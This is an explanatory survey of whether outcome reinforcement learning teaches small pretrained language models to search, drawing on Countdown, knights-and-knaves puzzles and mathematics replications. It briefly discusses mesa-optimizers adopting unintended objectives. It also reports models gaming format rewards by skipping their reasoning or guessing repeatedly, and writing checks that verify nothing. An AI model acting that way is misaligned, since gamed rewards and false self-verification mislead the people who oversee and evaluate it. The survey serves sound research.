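# Outcome reinforcement learning on small pretrained language models as a test of learned search

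## What learned search is and why small language models are used to study it

Learned search is a procedure, acquired in training, that generates candidate solutions, evaluates them against a goal and uses the results to choose what to try next. Programmers have long written search procedures by hand, such as chess programs that play out possible moves, score the resulting positions and look further along the better ones. Nobody writes the procedure in learned search. A training algorithm changes a neural network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) from arbitrary starting values until its outputs score well, and the resulting network may or may not solve problems by proposing and testing candidates.

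People who work on AI safety want to know whether a model has learned to search, because a system that searches can find plans its developers never thought of, and it ranks those plans by a standard that also comes from training. Learned search is easiest to look for in toy networks, which are small models trained from scratch on mazes or puzzles. But the safety concern is about frontier language models, the most capable at any given time, which are thousands of times larger and which outsiders can rarely retrain or take apart. Small pretrained language models, with about 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, fall between the two. A research group can train one on a puzzle, rewarding only correct final answers, and can afford to repeat the run with one thing changed.

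### Search and heuristics

A model that solves puzzles may be using memorized heuristics instead of search. These heuristics are rules that go straight from features of the problem to an answer, without trying anything out. They are enough for some tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a model that looks ahead.

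Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition concerns the system's internal algorithm, so good results alone cannot show that a system searches. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm. Likewise, a network that has stored the answers to ten thousand puzzles and a network that works them out will agree on all ten thousand. Their behavior differs on unfamiliar puzzles. It also differs after a failed first attempt, because a lookup table cannot use that failure to choose its next attempt.

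Most real solvers combine search with a heuristic, which is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes the heuristic among the parts of a search procedure. The others are a current state, a goal state, a queue of unexplored states, a way of expanding a state into its neighbors, a rule for which to explore first, pruning of hopeless branches, backtracking (going back to an earlier point to try another way), and a check against the goal. The better the heuristic, the less a solver needs to search, and with a perfect one it would get everything right on the first try. Whether a solver searches is therefore partly a question of how much it searches, which is much easier to judge when the candidates it considers are visible.

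### Written and internal search

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The model can therefore search in two ways. In written search, it writes out candidates and checks, which anyone can read. Internal search happens in the activations, the numbers the network computes to produce the next token, so the candidates don't appear in the text.

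*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of written search, in which every dead end appears in the trace and can be counted. The task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The trace starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, but neither is 10. It then returns to the original numbers and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6 and leads only to 11 and 1. Finally, it returns to the start again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves two fives that add up to 10.

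The model also uses this kind of text as working memory. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) compares step-by-step reasoning to a recurrent network, which carries a state from each step to the next, except that the state is stored outside the network as text. Because a model can write down an intermediate result and read it back later, it can carry out computations much longer than a single pass through its layers allows.

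Even a search written out in full leaves some steps implicit. The traces that Gandhi and colleagues used to train their model put states, goal checks and backtracking steps into words, but not the pruning or the estimates of which branch looked promising. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained a 17-million-parameter model on search traces with one intermediate step removed. It did better than a model trained on the full traces and roughly matched one trained only on correct solutions. This suggests that even a very small model can do a step of lookahead without writing it down.

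It is less clear to what extent larger models plan internally. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term latent planning for internal representations of future output that shape what a model generates. In a well-known example from Lindsey and colleagues, recounted in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude chooses a rhyme word before it completes the line. This is a kind of planning, but it would count as search only if the model also evaluated several candidate words against a goal.

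On tasks that need many dependent steps, language models seem to plan only a short way ahead internally. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states at each point in its written reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. In one task, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit in writing, and then passed 90%. On simpler questions, the early hidden states held a rough hint of the answer. This is decent evidence that models of this size do much of the computation for such tasks through the text they write. It is weaker evidence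 about brief internal comparisons between two possible next moves, because a probe for the final answer would miss those.

Written search is easier to study, but the text can mislead in two ways. *Opening the Black Box* reports that some models solve complex reasoning tasks while generating only filler dots, so extra tokens can support computation that nobody can read. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) observed a 3-billion-parameter model that remarked early in training when a result was "too high". Later it dropped these remarks and simply listed attempts until one worked. Counting the remarks would have suggested that verification was declining, even though the model was still trying candidates.

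### When training favors a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a search procedure. They distinguish the base optimizer, which is the training algorithm, from a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process for an objective it represents internally. Their main argument concerns whether training finds good actions in advance and stores the results as heuristics, or the model finds them at run time for the specific problem it is given.

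They sketch the trade-off in a toy model. Let an environment contain $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. A model that can do $x$ bits of searching on its own costs $f(x)$ to build, and training spreads whatever is left over the $N$ kinds of problem. Each problem then receives

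$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total, and training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest. If $f$ is smooth and gets steeper as $x$ grows, the best value lies where $f'(x)=N$, as long as the budget reaches that far: strengthening the model's own search pays until one more bit of it costs $N$ bits of training. To put invented numbers on this, take $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two kinds of problem the best $x$ is 1, and stored heuristics supply 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With twenty kinds the best $x$ is 10. The whole budget goes into search, and each problem gets 10 bits where heuristics alone would have supplied 5.

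Task diversity is therefore the first condition that favors mesa-optimizers. Another is computation at run time. A model that can save intermediate results and return to them has more room to search, while a penalty on computing time favors stored heuristics. Model size can favor search in two opposite ways. A larger model can represent more algorithms, including search procedures, but a tight size limit favors compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of turns for every maze. Training must also be able to reach a search procedure through the small steps of gradient descent, and a partial procedure may not improve the model's performance.

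Hubinger and colleagues argued for all of this without running experiments. They called their formula a toy model and expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Still, the conditions have close counterparts in language models that reason in text. The text serves as the memory, and an experimenter can vary the number of distinct puzzles, the permitted length of a response and the size of the model.

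A model that searches is a mesa-optimizer only if it also has its own objective and uses it to select outputs. That objective may differ from the one rewarded in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach doors or to reach red things. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects, its behavior may show which objective it learned. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search brings enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

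### Countdown

Many experiments on small models use Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In an example from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qin and colleagues state that the player must use every number exactly once, so under their rule 25 + 3 + 4 fails, although it also makes 32.

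A solver can treat the puzzle as a tree. At each move, it picks two of the available numbers and replaces them with the result of an operation. In the example, 30 − 25 = 5 leaves 3, 4 and 5, then 5 + 3 = 8 leaves 4 and 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 solves the puzzle. Each move leaves one fewer number, so four numbers take three moves. Each pair allows four operations. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) restricts subtraction to one order, and dividing two different whole numbers gives a whole number in at most one order.

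| Numbers available | Pairs | Possible moves (pairs × 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying the last column gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 search paths, the figure that Qin and colleagues use. Several paths can lead to essentially the same solution. The 8 in the example can also come from 30 + 3 = 33 and then 33 − 25 = 8, or from 25 − 3 = 22 and then 30 − 22 = 8.

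A computer can run through the 1,152 paths for four numbers instantly, but a model that has to write them all out must produce a lot of text. There are 46,080 paths for five numbers and about 2.8 million for six. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues stayed with four numbers partly because a search trace for five could run to 60,000 tokens. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the list of numbers grows. The same paper reports that roughly 12 million six-number puzzles are solvable, far too many for a small model to store easily one by one.

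The puzzle also suits the study of search because checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic, while finding one can take many attempts, and because success depends little on mathematical knowledge. Heuristics can help too. A player who notices that 32 is 8 × 4 can set the 4 aside and try to make 8 from the other numbers, which leaves far fewer branches to search. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model took that shortcut, worked through the branches or did some of each.

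Countdown helps much less with the other half of the mesa-optimizer question, which is what goal a model would adopt. The prompt states the target and the reward checks whether the model reached it, so a model can do perfectly by searching for whatever number the prompt names, without carrying any lasting objective from one puzzle to the next. If training instilled a slightly different goal, such as "write an expression the checker accepts", ordinary Countdown would never expose it, because the same answers satisfy both goals on every puzzle. The game can test whether a model learns to search, but testing which goal it adopts requires a task in which two goals earn the same reward during training and diverge afterwards, as with the red doors.

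### Training on final answers

Outcome reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its final answer, not for the steps leading to it. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The model generates a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt.
2. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
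3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the rollout compares with the rest of its group.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

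Suppose a model produces four rollouts for the puzzle with target 32. The first ends in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is correct. The second ends in 25 + 3 + 4, which leaves out the 30. The third omits the brackets, and 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 equals 17. The fourth reaches the length limit before giving an answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.

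Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. The only correct rollout in a group of sixteen gets about +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how questions get extra weight when their rollouts are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. When the rollouts all get the same reward, the signal disappears. If all four rollouts fail, for example, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle it never solves.

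Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout runs into three dead ends, backs out of each and then finds the answer, the update makes the dead ends and the backtracking more likely along with the answer. A reward for answers alone can therefore strengthen searching. It equally strengthens a lucky guess, and it discourages a careful search that reached the length limit before answering. Theorists have since studied when such a coarse signal can teach a model to search at all.

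GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model by capping the credit for changing the probability of a rollout's tokens, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it needs less hardware, which helps laboratories with few chips. The original form of GRPO has a known bias that can favor longer responses, so a model whose answers get longer during training has not necessarily begun to search.

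Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 5%, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. Training that raised $p$ to 80% would raise pass@1 to 80% but pass@64 only slightly, to nearly 100%, because the model could already find the solution in 64 attempts most of the time. Comparing results at large $k$ therefore helps to separate new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. This comparison needs care on Countdown, because blind guessing can also score well at large $k$. With three winning paths among 1,152, a blind guess succeeds once in 384 attempts on average, which gives a pass@1024 of about 93%.

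### Between toy networks and frontier models

A bridge experiment uses a system between toy networks and frontier models to test whether findings from toy networks carry over. The main reasons to run one are cost and control. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO directly to a very large base model (one with pretraining and no further tuning), an approach called zero-RL. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches. The chip time for that run cost about $202,000, not including the base model. Ten settings with three repetitions each would have cost about $6 million. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues could compare models and starting conditions freely because they used 3-billion-parameter models and 250-step runs, with code from TinyZero,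 an open replication of R1-Zero on Countdown.

Small pretrained models can search in ordinary language, unlike toy networks. The Countdown model of Gandhi, Lee and colleagues had 250 million parameters and learned from 500,000 puzzles in a fixed notation, so it could search only in that notation. A pretrained model can write that a result is too large or that a different pair of numbers might work, much as frontier models do. Its pretraining text also contains people checking sums and abandoning bad ideas, and some models reproduce this before they receive any reward. This makes pretrained models more realistic but harder to interpret. When one backtracks after reinforcement learning, the reward may have taught it the procedure or only made an existing habit more frequent, whereas the developers of a toy network know exactly which data taught it to backtrack.

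Small models also lack much that frontier models have. R1-Zero trained on mathematics, code and logic with responses of up to 65,536 tokens, whereas a Countdown run covers one kind of puzzle, so it poorly matches the diversity condition of Hubinger and colleagues. The finished R1 model also went through supervised fine-tuning and further training on human preferences, which a bare zero-RL experiment leaves out. Capacity also matters. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek advised others to use large models when testing reinforcement learning from scratch. The results of a trial at 30 billion parameters gave the company confidence to scale up to 660 billion. That trial was a practical bridge experiment, testing whether the training would work.

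DeepSeek also reported a success with a small model. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, Qwen2-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematics in its training, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The failed 7-billion-parameter attempt started from a different base model, so what a model has already learned may matter as much as its size.

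## Replications on Countdown, arithmetic and logic puzzles

The replications began with a claim in *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, that R1-Zero had developed advanced strategies by itself, such as checking its work and exploring alternatives. DeepSeek said it had only provided the right incentives, without teaching the model how to solve problems. It rewarded the model equally for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The prompt fixed this layout but gave no hints about what the reasoning should contain. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that examples of human reasoning would narrow what the model tried.

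Part of the evidence was a count of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", chosen by three people. The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one response the model broke off its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. Other researchers adopted the phrase for any sudden appearance of reflective behavior.

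These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so a model that reflected at a constant rate per token would also have written "wait" more often. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, about when the use of "wait" rose sharply, and it attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to the higher limit.

### Countdown for under $30

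Within about a week, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the recipe on two small tasks, Countdown and multiplication, in *TinyZero*. Countdown is the more informative task, because multiplication has a fixed written method and a model can get better at it without searching. They report that a 3-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family developed self-verification and search "all on its own", and that anyone could see this happen for less than $30. The chip time for R1-Zero cost several thousand times as much. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to learn to reason.

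The TinyZero data consists of 327,680 training puzzles and 1,024 unseen test puzzles. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reused the data with a reward of 1 for a correct equation and 0 for anything else. A model can't have memorized the answers to the test puzzles, but it may solve them with good heuristics instead of search.

"All on its own" is accurate in the sense that nobody showed the model worked examples of search between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model may still have learned something about search from its pretraining text.

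*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) includes an output from a model trained on Countdown by reinforcement learning alone. The numbers are 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8, and the target is 194. The model first adds all five numbers and gets 86. It restates the target, then multiplies 45 by 2, adds the other three numbers and gets 129. It then writes that this doesn't work and that it needs a better combination. The output has most of the parts of learned search, and multiplying is a sensible response to a total that is too low. But one transcript cannot show that the low total caused the switch to multiplication. Testing that would require editing the first total and checking whether the second attempt changes.

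Training on Countdown does not always lead to text like this. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning almost disappeared. One of them had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. It wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, although the sum is 504, and then repeated a closing tag dozens of times. Models can also write checks that don't verify anything. In a case from *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model used the number 6 twice, wrote that it had used each number only once, and declared its answer correct. A written check is poor evidence that the model verified its answer unless it would have written something different if the answer were wrong.

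The gain in accuracy is easier to reproduce. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), GRPO on 20,000 puzzles raised the newer Qwen3-4B-Base from 1.3% to 51.1% on four-number Countdown. The reward depended on format as well as arithmetic, so part of the rise may come from learning the answer format the checker accepts. Still, blind guessing could not come close to 51% in single responses, so the model must be searching, using good heuristics, or both.

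### Why the smallest models fail

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of model sizes on Countdown in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with PPO and with GRPO, tuning the learning rate and the drift penalty separately for each. They also tried evolution strategies, which make 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, score each copy's answers, and move the parameters toward the changes that scored well. The table gives accuracy in percent, with their best reinforcement learning runs in the third column.

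| Model | Before training | Best PPO or GRPO run | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model failed here too, although this was the instruction-tuned version and Pan and colleagues used the base model. *RLiD* (2026) also closely matches the next row, with about 14% for Qwen2.5-1.5B after GRPO.

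But the last column shows that size alone does not explain the failure. Evolution strategies used the same kind of reward and got the smallest model to 14.4%, probably because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of being correct, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will contain a success, and about three in a hundred groups of thirty will. Evolution strategies explore by changing the model itself, so they can reach behavior that the original model almost never samples. Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their accuracy figures don't show whether the improved 0.5-billion-parameter model searches or only guesses better, so the result is stronger evidence about the training method than about search.

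### Knights and knaves

Countdown is a single puzzle that involves a lot of arithmetic. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead used knights and knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave), and the solver must work out who is which. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave, and because her statement is false, Oliver is a knight.

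A puzzle with $n$ characters has $2^n$ possible assignments, or 8 for three characters and 256 for eight. A solver can test them one at a time, or assume something about one character, follow the consequences, and back up if they lead to a contradiction.

Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model, so their experiment was not zero-RL. They trained it for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 within the first 1,000 steps.

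They also tested for memorization. They took training puzzles, changed one character's statement or the order of the statements, and measured how many of the puzzles the model had solved it could still solve. Their score is

$$\text{LiMem}=\text{Acc}\times(1-\text{CR}),$$

where Acc is accuracy on the original puzzles and CR is the share of solved puzzles that survive the change. A model with 90% accuracy that keeps 80% of its solutions scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Under reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose while this score barely moved or even fell. When they instead fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct responses, the memorization score rose quickly and accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Together with the eight-person result, this is good evidence that the model learned a general method, though it could be a method of deduction with little trial and error.

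The training also raised scores on competition mathematics, by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. The transfer suggests that the model learned something broader than tricks for knights-and-knaves puzzles. It may have learned to test possibilities, or just to work at greater length.

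The reward in this experiment scored both the final answer and its format. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and a missing one lost 2, with another point gained or lost for format. Under the first version of the rules, the model avoided reasoning by skipping the reasoning section, filling it with the words "thinking process here", or guessing repeatedly. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules until these outputs no longer earned a reward. Repeated guessing is a crude search without checking, so the rules steered the model toward a particular style of written reasoning.

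One of their sample responses shows how hard such text is to interpret. William claims that he and Chloe are both knights. The trained model considers this, writes that it hasn't yet looked at Chloe's statement, and then concludes that William cannot be a knight because that "would lead to a contradiction". This is correct, because if William were a knight, Chloe would be one too, so Lily would be one, and Lily says that William is a knave. But the model had written none of those steps. It may have worked through them internally, or guessed and added a phrase that usually comes with such conclusions.

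Xie and colleagues found no sudden "aha moment". Reflection, exploration and verification already appeared by step 10, and words such as "check" and "verify" became more common gradually. Ten small updates are very few for learning a new procedure, so the model probably had these habits before reinforcement learning began. They also compared two runs that used the same starting model but different settings and puzzle difficulty. In one run the model improved while its responses got slightly shorter, and in the other its responses kept getting longer without any improvement.

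### Ten base models on mathematics

Both puzzle experiments used Qwen models, as did Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025). They published their first report on 25 January 2025 but had run many of the experiments before DeepSeek published. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average score from 30.2% to 48.8%. The model's responses first got shorter, because it stopped mixing in program code, and then got longer. The researchers reported that the model showed self-reflection after only a few training steps.

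The same group then extended the test to ten base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 school and competition problems, choosing easier problems for weaker models. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before | After |
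|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |

Every model improved, including the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that fails on Countdown. That model solved 36.7% of the school word problems in GSM8K before training, so many of its rollouts earned a reward from the start. When Zeng and colleagues gave the larger Mistral-7B hard problems, it rarely earned a reward, its responses grew longer, and training collapsed.

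Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, but length was a poor sign of reflection. Some of the growth came from responses that never ended. Mistral-7B often wrote gibberish in several languages until it hit the length limit, though its accuracy more than tripled. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the length of finished responses separately. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in their January report, this length stayed roughly flat, and the swings in average length came mostly from responses that hit the limit.

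To look at behavior directly, they had GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, label responses to olympiad problems for backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. The results differed widely from model to model:

- Qwen2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviors often from the start and changed little, although both gained about 15 points in accuracy.
- In the two smallest Qwen models, the share of responses that set subgoals rose four- to fivefold, with smaller increases in verification and enumeration.
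- Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.
- In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from almost 0% of responses to about 50%.
- Mistral-7B showed little of any of them before or after.

Word counts missed some of the verification that GPT-4o labeled, because many of the checks were recalculations that used none of the listed words. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, words like "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training, while GPT-4o found more and more verification. But the labels have their own biases. Zeng and colleagues counted the share of responses that contained a behavior at least once, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. Their instructions also told GPT-4o to actively look for beneficial behaviors. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise from almost nothing to half of all responses, but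 either could account for part of the smaller increases.

Their evidence that training added ability also comes from Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME and AMC problems, the trained model's pass@k was 13 to 30 points above the base model's at every $k$ they tried, up to 128. More reliable use of existing abilities would not explain a gap that persists at large $k$. DeepSeek had found no such gain in *DeepSeekMath*, so the result was a surprise. It covers one model and two small sets of problems, and it doesn't show which new behavior, if any, produced the extra solutions.

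### The missing comparison

The most reliable finding across these experiments is that rewarding correct answers raises accuracy. It did so on Countdown, logic puzzles and mathematics, with three algorithms and in four model families, as long as the starting model succeeded often enough to earn some reward. The size of the gain is less predictable. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues found that a Qwen and a Llama model responded very differently to the same Countdown training. Responses often get longer, but accuracy can improve without that. Backtracking and verification became more frequent in only some models, and Qwen2.5-7B and 32B improved without this change.

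Where searching does become more common, there are two main explanations. Reinforcement learning may sharpen a model's preference for reasoning paths it already knows, or it may lead the model to explore more within a response by chaining steps into longer solutions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) treats these as rival hypotheses, but a run like TinyZero is consistent with both.

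As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model searches in 1% of its rollouts and solves the puzzle in 30% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. If each round of training kept only the correct rollouts and taught the model to imitate them, the odds that it searches would rise sixfold per round. The share of rollouts with search would go from 1% to about 6%, 27%, 69% and 93% in four rounds. The model would search the same way as before, only more often. Yet a researcher who read 100 outputs before training would have had a 37% chance of seeing no search, and could then have mistaken it for a new ability when it appeared during training. A model that did invent search during training could produce the same curve.

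This applies even to Mistral-Small-24B, because "almost 0%" leaves room for a rare habit. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, as both Pan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did, doesn't help much either. Xie and colleagues found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B learned at nearly the same rate, but both had been pretrained on the same text. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a second run with the same reward, puzzles and model size, but with the habit added to or removed from the starting model.

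## What the models already did before reinforcement learning

Soon after DeepSeek described the "aha moment" of R1-Zero, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported similar moments in base models. The researchers gave 500 competition mathematics questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 685-billion-parameter model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Nearly all the models showed self-reflection in some responses. In one, DeepSeek-V3-Base broke off a calculation about Pascal's triangle, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. R1-Zero showed self-reflection more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning increased the frequency of a behavior that was already present.

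A base model's starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions with several prompt templates. It averaged 0.0% over five benchmarks with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and 38.2% with the question alone. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make the models behave as if they had already been partly fine-tuned. When training starts with an unsuitable template, part of the gain comes from the model recovering an ability that the template had hidden.

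Liu and colleagues also traced GRPO's bias toward longer responses to the original formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, so the update discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting longer and longer.

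### Does reflection help?

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They picked questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without, which is some evidence that reflection is not the source of R1-Zero's ability.

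d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed the same question through training. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid, and had GPT-4o mark the responses in which the model changed its strategy midway. Such shifts appeared in about 6% of more than a million responses and did not become more common or more helpful as training went on.

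Over all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of responses with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This comparison needs care because the model shifted most often on Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, and that alone lowers the average for shifted responses. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and shifted responses were still about 8 percentage points less accurate after controlling for the problem. On crosswords, where shifts were rare, shifted responses were more accurate, at 20.1% against 9.6%.

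Even that doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model is more likely to change course when its first approach is failing. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model to reconsider and had it answer again, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so it provides little evidence about whether changes of course become more common in runs where the model improves a lot.

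### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower and easier question of where models get the word "wait". They counted it in the output of 120 models, mostly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and grouped the models by how their developers had trained them. They treated the word as near-absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000.

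| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

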